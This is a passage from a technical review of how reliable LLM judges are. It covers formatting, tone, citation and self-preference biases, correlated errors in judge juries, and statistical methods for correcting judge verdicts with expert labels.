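Four of Soumik's five LLM judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain prose with the same content. To check whether Markdown makes answers easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are a small sample, but the gap is wide. A developer using such a judge to compare a system that writes in bullet points with one that writes paragraphs could mistake a difference in formatting for one in quality.

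Lukassen and colleagues provide the best recent figures on tone. They tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper alternative to ordinary judge models that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. They had a model rewrite one of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and left the other unchanged. When the better answer had the emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary judge models from 2026 were less biased overall, but the same kinds of prompt tended to mislead them.

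Few professional analyses are angry or fearful, so a confident tone, such as that of Xu's empty but authoritative clauses, is a more realistic worry. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve biases and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model from early 2025, was highly susceptible to several.

Citation bias is harder to test because real citations make an analysis better. Lukassen and colleagues used fake ones, which they added to the better answer in some prompts and to the worse answer in others. A judge that treats the fake citation as real will be misled when the worse answer has it, while a judge that penalizes it may unfairly reject the better answer. The 2026 judge models were also affected. A judge that can't open sources can't reliably tell real citations from fake ones, so in a literature review it may reward an analysis just for looking scholarly.

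Some of the typed decision models also favored an answer when told that most people preferred it or that a famous model had written it. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving such information out of the prompt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews research that found text planted in an analysis can also sway a judge.

### Supplied scores

Some evaluators deliberately put scores in the prompt, such as an earlier reviewer's grade. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) studied how this affects AI reviews of 98 published papers in the allied health professions, which specialists had scored from 1 to 4 by the criteria of Britain's national research assessment. Preiss and Yang gave three models, the largest of them Llama-3.1-405B, each possible score in turn.

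The models' final score matched the supplied one 31.89% of the time. A model that ignored the supplied score and always gave a paper the same grade would have matched it 25% of the time, so the models rarely copied it outright. The supplied score still had some influence on the final score, with a correlation of 0.32 between the two.

When the supplied score was the specialists' own, accuracy improved in every setting. Llama-3.1-405B matched the specialists on 63.9% of papers without their score and on 84.4% with it. The model had been given the answer, so this isn't evidence of better judgment. An evaluator who shows a judge the experts' scores before measuring its agreement with them will overestimate that agreement.

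The written reasons changed along with the scores. When the supplied score corrected a grade that had been too low, the review typically described more strengths and fewer weaknesses. When it corrected a grade that had been too high, the review praised novelty less. But the reviews with lowered grades still covered only 24% of the weaknesses that the specialists had raised, hardly more than the 20% in reviews that stayed too generous.

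### Remedies

Telling a judge to ignore a feature is the easiest remedy, but it isn't enough. The prompt Lukassen and colleagues used already included an instruction to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

Soumik compared several other remedies on MT-Bench and LLMBar. LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one. The table gives agreement with the human verdicts, averaged over the five judges in the published results.

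| Remedy | Judge calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Judge both orders, call it a tie if they disagree | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Score five criteria | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Reason step by step before the verdict | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| All three together | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Having the judge reason first was the only remedy that helped on both benchmarks. It needs no extra call, though the judge writes more text. Most of the gain came from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which rose from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar. Reasoning first also reduced Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still large. No remedy reliably reduced the preference for padding.

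Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments and appears to lower accuracy on LLMBar, partly because of how the benchmark is scored. LLMBar's correct answers include no ties, so every tie from the judge counts as a mistake, even on pairs where a single verdict would have been right by luck. The loss is much smaller in a ranking of systems that counts a tie as half a win for each side.

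Letting a judge answer "equal" so that it doesn't have to guess can make its verdicts less consistent when the order of the summaries is swapped. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, adding this option to a plain request for the better summary increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, often because a judge answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement between orders rose from 53% to 70%.

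The option worked better when judges also analyzed both summaries in writing before comparing them on one criterion at a time. Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either change, which was often less consistent than asking for one overall verdict. The improved method also had a lower disagreement rate than asking for an overall verdict in seven of eight settings. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, where verdicts conflicted on 28% of pairs when the model only picked the better summary and on 36% under the improved method.

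The improved method also produced far fewer decisions. Judges named the same winner in both orders in 9% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 37% to 73% when they analyzed the summaries but couldn't answer "equal". An evaluator would therefore need many more pairs to rank the same systems. The study had no human verdicts, so it is not known whether people would have called those summaries equal.

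Evaluators can also equalize the texts before judging. Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words in each summary and send it back for revision until it was close to the target length. The longer summary then won 57% of the time instead of 74%. However, a strict word limit may change what a literature review covers, and the evaluation would then no longer test the reviews that users receive. Converting every review to the same formatting is less drastic.

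Google published guidance on auditing judge models in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes its three recommendations. Teams should run the judge several times on the same output to check whether its scores are stable, and compare its verdicts with those of human experts using a chance-corrected measure. They should also use several judges, for instance by giving each a single criterion, so that polished writing has less influence on the accuracy score.

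A stability test can't detect the position and length biases that the guidance warns about, as Qwen 3 8B's near-perfect repeatability shows. Norman and colleagues recommend swapping the order as well as repeating the prompt. A developer of a literature review system can add pairs made from the system's own reviews, with some padded, some cut and some stripped of formatting. A person can then check that each edit made the intended change. With 200 pairs for one type of edit, a preference score like Soumik's has a margin of error of at most about 0.14.

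## Self-preference and errors that judge models share

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own text, or text by other models in its family, higher than the text's quality warrants. Swapping the order of two literature reviews, or padding one of them, can't reveal this bias. It matters most to developers who compare their own system with a competitor's, since one of the two often runs on the judge model or a closely related model.

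A judge may rank its own work first because that work is the best. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score their own and one another's work without telling them who had produced it. Kimi K2.6 gave its own work an average of 4.88 out of 7 and the others' work 3.79, the widest gap in its own favor of any judge. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's work among the best, so much of that gap probably reflects quality.

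To tell self-preference from a correct verdict, an evaluator needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. The known answer is enough for a mathematics problem, but for an analysis the measure has to come from experts, as in the clinical study where GPT-5.5 rated its own answers higher than physicians rated them.

### Tests with known answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, but it also chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong. Both figures are possible because its answer was seldom the wrong one.

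In mathematics and general knowledge, the stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. A developer who looks only at a strong judge's overall accuracy could easily miss this.

Chen and colleagues found that the problem shrank when judges reasoned at length before giving a verdict. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) later found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that reasoning first helped some judges and made others worse.

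### Possible causes

Models may prefer their own writing because they recognize it. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models that were better at recognizing their own news summaries also favored them more. The models they tested are now obsolete, and they didn't fully separate self-preference from differences in quality.

Roytburg and colleagues tested another explanation, that a judge is bad at evaluating any answer to a question it got wrong itself. For each of these questions, they measured how likely the judge was to choose its own wrong answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

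Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way remained. On general-knowledge questions, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of about 35%, and other models' wrong answers equally often. Qwen2.5-72B still showed some self-preference, with figures of 62% and 43%. When the researchers repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 20 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that result depends on another judge model.

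Shared blind spots can distort a ranking even when the judge doesn't recognize its own answers. Suppose a judge model and a rival each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 10 of the questions they miss are the same. The judge grades perfectly on the 80 questions it can answer and guesses with even odds on the other 20. All 20 of its own mistakes are among those guesses, so about 10 of them pass and its score rises from 80 to about 90. The rival gets 70 passes on the questions the judge can answer and about 10 on the rest, so its score stays at about 80. Hiding which model wrote each answer wouldn't remove the judge's ten-point lead, but giving the judge correct reference answers could.

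There is also evidence that judges favor their own output partly because they recognize it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on programming problems where running the code shows whether it passes each test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed code by the rate for unrelated models' failed code, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each piece of code. The ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it didn't identify.

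This is consistent with recognition causing self-preference, but doesn't prove it. The code a model identifies as its own may be its most typical code, with the kinds of mistakes it is worst at noticing.

GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at about 20. It rarely passed other models' failed code, so even a modest error rate on its own code would produce a high ratio. Its failures may also be subtler than those of weaker models. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers about equally hard to judge, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, which is still very high.

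The remaining explanation is familiarity. Text has low perplexity when a language model assigns high probability to the words in it. In 2024 Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued that judges favor low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity. If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear among equally familiar texts, but Pombal and colleagues still found a ratio of 1.48 on the programming problems in the most familiar quarter of texts. The ratio was only 1.03 on medical answers from HealthBench, so familiarity might explain more there. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines two related influences in open-ended tasks, answer style and the data used in the later stages of a model's training.

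### The effect of an authorship label

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues published an experiment that separates the author's identity from the text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models wrote no text, so there was no writing style to recognize, but a simple classifier could still identify the model from its selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

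The models first judged all 300 selections blind, rating each from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge leniency, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average difference was 0.003 points.

For the second part, the researchers made 40 pairs for each judge, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost the same. The judge then rated each selection alone, once labeled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. With three repetitions, this came to 4,800 ratings.

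| Average score, 1 to 7 | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, while the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own work than when they were labeled as another model's. Compared with the blind ratings, six judges both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labeled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's.

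The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 AI-written research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The true author again had no significant effect.

Leaving authorship out of the prompt prevents this bias, but that is difficult when a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the conversation may show who wrote them. Removing the label also may not be enough for a literature review of several thousand words, because a judge could recognize its style. The blind results came from lists of story ingredients, which give a judge little to recognize.

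### How self-preference affects scores

Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with rubrics than in pairwise comparisons. Some remained even with criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contains commas.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave its own answers more than 4 extra points out of 100, after an adjustment for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B gave its own answers nearly 11 extra points. The two Llama models showed no clear self-preference. Scores were more prone to self-preference on criteria that describe a fault, such as giving inaccurate information, than on those that describe a merit. They were also more prone to it on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy.

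These figures measure how far a judge departed from the majority verdict of five judge models, including one from OpenAI, rather than from physicians' verdicts. They would therefore not show any leniency towards GPT-5's answers that all five models shared.

### When judge models agree

Evaluators who have no expert verdicts sometimes report that several judge models agree. One example is *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on written exams for Brazilian judges. Twenty-three models answered 74 questions, some of which required a complete civil or criminal judgment. Two Gemini models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the answers using the official marking criteria.

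The four judges ranked the 23 models almost identically. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.984. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve because the models' average scores varied widely, from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10. The judges agreed less on how good the answers were. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave the top system 7.43 and GPT-5.1 gave it 6.45.

Pires and colleagues didn't compare the judges' scores with any human grades, and they acknowledge that judges can agree and still be wrong. Their result shows that replacing one of these judges with another would hardly change the ranking, but not that a Brazilian examiner would produce the same ranking or that an answer with a score of 7 deserves it. The gap between judge and examiner could be large, as it was between GPT-4o and the official committee on the Polish adjudicators' exam. If several judges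 had all missed the same legal errors on that exam, they would still have agreed with one another.

In one check, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the marking criteria and had it write answers, which the judges scored 9.96 on average. The judges can evidently recognize an answer that follows the criteria closely, but this is little evidence of whether they notice a legal error that the criteria don't mention. In a second check, the researchers compared the score each judge gave its own answers with the other three judges' scores. The largest difference was 0.62 points, for Gemini 3 Pro, which was also the most generous judge for 19 of the 23 models. The comparison makes strong self-preference in any one judge unlikely, but can't rule out a preference that all four share.

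### How much a jury adds

Combining several judges into a jury seems an obvious remedy. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and decide by majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a jury that decides by majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If the judges always make their mistakes on the same items, the jury is no more accurate than a single judge.

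Real judge models seem closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. Three of the four tests used short texts, each labeled by 100 people, for example on whether one sentence follows from another. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two answers. The last column of the table below shows the jury's estimated accuracy if its members had made their errors independently.

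| Test | Best single judge | Jury of nine | Jury with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Kohli converts the overlap between errors into a number of independent votes. If *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of votes is

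$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

On MNLI, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7 votes, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. Having the models reason before answering made their errors more alike, which slightly reduced the number of independent votes they were equivalent to.

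All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on only about 0.02%.

Using judges from different companies helped surprisingly little. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of only 0.44.

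These tests probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the items, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may have been defensible readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Nobody has measured how much judges' errors overlap on long analyses.

Comparing a jury with the best judge is also a little unfair to the jury, because an evaluator needs correct labels to know which judge is best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items and the jury on 72.0%, so using the jury was better, on average, than picking a judge at random.

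A jury can also reduce self-preference, because each member has only one vote. When Pombal and colleagues tested a jury from five model families, GPT-5's ratio on the programming problems fell from about 20 to 4.2. Some of the remaining self-preference came from shared errors, as the judges tended to pass the same failed code. A jury didn't help in Feng and colleagues' clinical study, where every member judged its own answers among others.

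### Modeling shared errors

Majority voting counts every agreement between judges as evidence of quality. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate agreement about quality from agreement with other causes, such as a shared preference for long answers.

Their method starts with a table of scores from many judges on many texts and works out which judges' scores go together after accounting for all the others. It then splits that pattern into two parts:

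$$\Theta = S - L$$

Here *Θ* is the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix. *S* contains direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model, and *L* contains the influence of a few hidden factors that affect many judges. The method assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality and treats the rest as sources of shared error. It then combines the scores using weights based on how closely each judge's scores follow the quality factor. A second version handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences.

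The researchers tested CARE on 12 public datasets with human labels, using 11 to 20 small models as judges. On all six datasets with numerical ratings, it came closer to the human ratings than the alternatives did. Its largest improvement over majority voting was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, where it improved on a plain average of the judges' scores by only 9%. Over the six datasets, its error was about 15% lower than that of a plain average.

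On five of the six datasets of classifications and preferences, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method. In one set of summary comparisons, CARE's accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 71.8% for the best alternative. But the choice of version mattered a lot. On a dataset of Reddit users' preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, which was worse than majority voting at 62.6%. An evaluator would need some human labels to know which version to use.

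The assumption about quality is also risky. If every judge in a jury responds more strongly to length than to quality, CARE will treat length as quality. When this seems possible, Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest checking the results against a small set of human-rated texts. Reweighting the judges cannot correct a mistake they all make, such as accepting the same non-existent legal provision.

Kohli doubts that better ways of combining votes can achieve much. In Kohli's tests, the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the real jury and one with independent errors. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit, but didn't test CARE itself. The results aren't necessarily in conflict, because CARE's judges had at most 14 billion parameters and probably had more obvious biases to remove. Testing CARE with a jury of the strongest current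 models would be useful.

### Choosing a judge

A developer should choose a judge from a different model family than the systems being tested. Using another model from the same family isn't enough. GPT-5 wrongly passed failed code from other models in its family about 12 times as often as failed code from unrelated models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family solely for judging, but warns that the bias may persist because different model families share much of their training data.

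Often no unrelated judge is strong enough, particularly when the leading models are all competing. The developer can then use judges from several families and recalculate the ranking without each judge's verdicts on its own family. If the order changes, the original ranking isn't safe to rely on. If it stays the same, self-preference is a less likely explanation for the result, but errors that all the judges share remain possible.

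Using a judge from a different model family doesn't solve the problem of self-preference when AI-written analyses are compared with human-written ones. Every judge model, including each member of a jury, is more closely related to the AI writers than to the human ones. Self-preference may be one reason why Qwen3-235B ranked the human drafts in *LitReview Arena* so much lower than the experts did, but no study has shown this. Qwen may have been responding to length, formatting or something else that the AI drafts had in common.

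Authorship labels could bias the result in the opposite direction. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which judge models ranked text highest when it was labeled as an expert's, lower when it was labeled as an ordinary person's, and lowest when it was labeled as a language model's. An evaluator should therefore hide who wrote each analysis and have experts judge at least some of the same pairs before reporting that AI-written analyses are better or worse than human ones.

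## Combining a few expert verdicts with many from a judge model

An evaluator can use expert verdicts on some analyses to find out what mistakes a judge model makes, and then correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. The calibration set is the analyses that both the experts and the judge have labeled. The alternative annotator test uses a similar set to decide whether a judge can replace an expert, but correction is less demanding, because a judge that passes too many bad analyses is still useful if the evaluator knows how many it passes.

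Correction works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on new texts as it did on the calibration set. This assumption resembles the fourth premise in the case for judge models, that agreement with experts will hold for new systems and texts.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge model decides whether each literature review is good enough to use, and the experts' verdicts are the standard. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good reviews that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad reviews that it fails. If *θ* is the true share of good reviews, then

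$$\text{judge pass rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

The second term is the bad reviews that the judge wrongly passes. Solving for *θ* gives the corrected pass rate:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{judge pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating, using an imperfect test, how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. The table shows how the formula can change the result of a comparison between two systems.

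| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge pass rate | 80% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Corrected pass rate | 66.7% | 72.0% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 66.7% | 53.3% |

The judge puts A first only because it passes half of A's bad reviews but a fifth of B's. The last row shows the result if the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on A and also uses them for B. A then appears to be 13 points ahead, when it is really 5 points behind. Using the same error rates for both systems cannot change their order and only widens the gap, because the formula subtracts the same number from both pass rates and divides both by the same number. The evaluator therefore has to calibrate the judge separately for each system.

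The denominator of the formula is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad reviews equally often. It also affects the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate on *n* reviews, $q_0$ is its specificity measured on $m_0$ bad reviews, and $q_1$ is its sensitivity measured on $m_1$ good ones. Running the judge on more reviews shrinks only the first term.

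Suppose the judge reads 10,000 of A's reviews and experts label 100 of them, finding 67 good and 33 bad. The corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, nearly all of it from the small number of expert labels. The experts' own pass rate has a margin of only 9 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. For B, on which the judge is more accurate, the correction helps slightly, reducing the margin from 9 points to 7. The formula wastes information because it uses the expert labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate directly how many reviews are good.

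Lee and colleagues prefer the formula anyway because the expert labels don't have to come from a random sample of the reviews under test. A calibration set of half good and half bad reviews works even for a system that writes mostly good ones, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If they stayed the same across all systems, one set of expert labels would be enough.

### Whether error rates carry over to new systems

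Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this on coding agents (AI systems that fix software) because their work can be checked by running it. Thirty-five agents had each written fixes for the same 250 bugs, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol then judged each fix from the bug report and the code alone.

The judges' specificity varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol wrongly accepted 2% of the failed fixes from one agent and 69% of those from another. All three judges accepted a larger share of the failed fixes from better agents, even when Li compared agents on the same bugs. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its rate of wrongly accepted fixes averaged 0.82. Li found the same pattern in eight agents built on different software. A strong agent's failures probably look more like successes, although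 the study shows only a correlation.

The judges still ranked the 35 agents fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 to 0.79. They were less reliable at showing whether a new version was better than the last, which is what a developer usually needs to decide. Li had chosen 20 pairs of successive versions, giving 60 comparisons across the three judges. In eight of them, the judge's verdicts showed a significant improvement that the tests did not confirm. One update left the success rate almost unchanged (down 0.4 points), but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6. No judge's verdicts showed a significant improvement where the tests showed a significant decline, or the reverse.

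Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one raised the average error in the comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5. For a typical agent, GPT-5 mini wrongly accepted 66% of failed fixes and wrongly rejected 13% of working ones, so its *J* was about 0.2. The correction divides by *J*, which multiplies any mismatch between the two versions by about five.

Results from code may not carry over to prose, since a bad literature review may be easier or harder to recognize than a bad fix. Li also reanalyzed 1,106 expert-labeled attempts at web tasks. Reusing one agent's calibration for another raised the average error there from 4.3 points to 6.7, a smaller increase than for code. This is direct evidence against the fourth premise, at least when comparing versions of similar quality.

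Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that in one simple case a judge always ranks better systems in reverse order. The questions are yes-or-no, and the judge uses its own answers as the key. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. System C gets those 80 right and 5 more, and system D gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge's key and each remaining mistake matches it, so the judge scores C at 95 and D at 85, when the true scores are 85 and 95. Real systems don't improve this neatly, but the example shows why a judge that worked well on last year's systems may fail on better ones.

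### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different correction, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Experts label a random sample of the analyses. The evaluator subtracts the judge's average on that sample from the experts' average, then adds the difference to the judge's average on the remaining analyses. The method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

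Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 reviews. On another 100 reviews from the same system, the experts pass 62% and the judge passes 69%. The judge is 7 points too generous on the shared reviews, so the corrected estimate is

$$0.70 + (0.62 - 0.69) = 0.63$$

If *N* is the number of reviews that only the judge reads and *n* the number that both read, the variance of this estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{judge})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{judge} - \text{expert})}{n}$$

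With 10,000 reviews, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual reviews. Suppose that, of the 100 shared reviews, the judge passes 12 that the experts fail and fails 5 that they pass. The margin of error is then 8 points, compared with 9.5 points for the experts' 62% alone. Having the judge assess a million more reviews would leave it at 8. If the judge had disagreed with the experts on 27 reviews instead of 17, with the same 7-point difference, the margin would be 10 points, making the corrected estimate less precise than the experts' verdicts alone.

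A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a closely related method. It uses the large set to estimate how often the judge passes a review, and the small set to estimate how often experts pass the reviews that the judge passed and the ones it failed. In the example, the experts passed 57 of the 69 reviews that the judge passed (83%) and 5 of the 31 that it failed (16%). The judge passed 70% of the large set and failed 30%, and weighting the experts' pass rates by those shares gives an overall estimate of 62.7%, with a margin of about 7.4 points. The 100 expert labels are then as informative as 166 would be without the judge.

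*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the two corrections on multiple-choice questions, using an answer key in place of the experts. The table shows the estimated lead of one small model, Gemma 3 12B, over another, Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Lead in points, judged by Mistral Large | Lead in points, judged by Gemma 4 31B |
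|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −21.8 (−34 to −12) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, per model | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+6 to +24) | +13.7 (+4 to +22) |

Sharing the error rates gave the wrong model a large and apparently certain lead. Measuring them separately removed the false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead. The PPI++ interval missed the true value with Mistral Large as the judge and barely included it with Gemma 4 31B. No method worked well, because both judges were bad at recognizing Gemma 3's wrong answers. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

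On mathematics questions the two models were practically tied, and neither judge's *J* differed significantly between them. Using the same error rates for both models still gave Qwen a significant lead of 6 to 9 points, while PPI++ estimated the difference at less than one point. Finding no significant difference in *J* doesn't make it safe to share error rates, so Fiedler recommends publishing each judge's *J* for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models.

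Both corrections treat the experts' verdicts as correct, so they estimate what the experts would have said about all 10,000 reviews, including any mistakes.

### How many expert verdicts a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge model is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, even the best such correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, no matter how many analyses the judge scores.

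The proof has two steps. The first concerns the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. No unbiased method can make the expert labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels are worth at most 133. To replace nine out of ten expert labels, a judge would need a correlation of about 0.95.

The second step shows that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is no higher than the system's pass rate. Suppose 90 of a system's 100 answers are good. A judge that fails all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Only half of the answers it fails are bad, and the formula gives a factor of 1.8. A judge that passes everything also agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but it saves no labels. As a system improves, its bad answers become rarer, and the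 judge's mistakes start to outnumber them.

The theorem applies when verdicts are pass-or-fail, estimates are unbiased and experts label a random sample. Dorner and colleagues extend it to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but only for prediction-powered inference. Choosing the sample strategically instead of at random could in principle beat the limit, but in their tests it rarely did for the best systems.

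The condition about accuracy matters most, and it doesn't hold when judging is much easier than doing the work. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can cut the number of expert labels needed to a quarter. Exact rubrics can reduce that number further. In the study of professional files by Singh and colleagues, the judge's kappa with an expert was 0.911. A correlation of about that size would make each expert label worth nearly six labels used without a judge, if each criterion counted as a separate item. But experts had already spent hours writing each of those rubrics.

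In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested leading models from 2024 as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when strong judges evaluated a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the systems developers want to evaluate.

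Li later applied the limit to comparisons between two versions of a system, where the savings in expert labels are usually even smaller. Two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the experts' verdicts on them differ on only a few tasks, and the judge has to be right about those. On the expert-labeled web tasks, adding the judges' verdicts could be equivalent to having 1.64 times as many expert labels for estimating one agent's success rate, but only 1.30 times as many for estimating the difference between two agents. For the coding agents, with 80 labeled tasks, adding the judge narrowed the interval by 5%.

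### Giving the judge expert-labeled examples

Expert verdicts can also go into the judge's prompt. Zhao and colleagues did this for literature reviews with LitJudge, without changing the judge model. Before each comparison, a program retrieves up to three past comparisons of reviews with a similar structure and three on similar topics, along with the experts' verdicts. It also adds three suggestions for future research from human-written reviews.

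With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the rank correlation with the experts' ranking of ten competitors rose from 0.467 to 0.792 on overall utility. It rose most on research suggestions, from 0.430 to 0.842, and hardly changed on literature coverage. For stronger judges, the correlation on overall utility also rose, from 0.77 to 0.95 with GPT-5.4 and from 0.81 to 0.98 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

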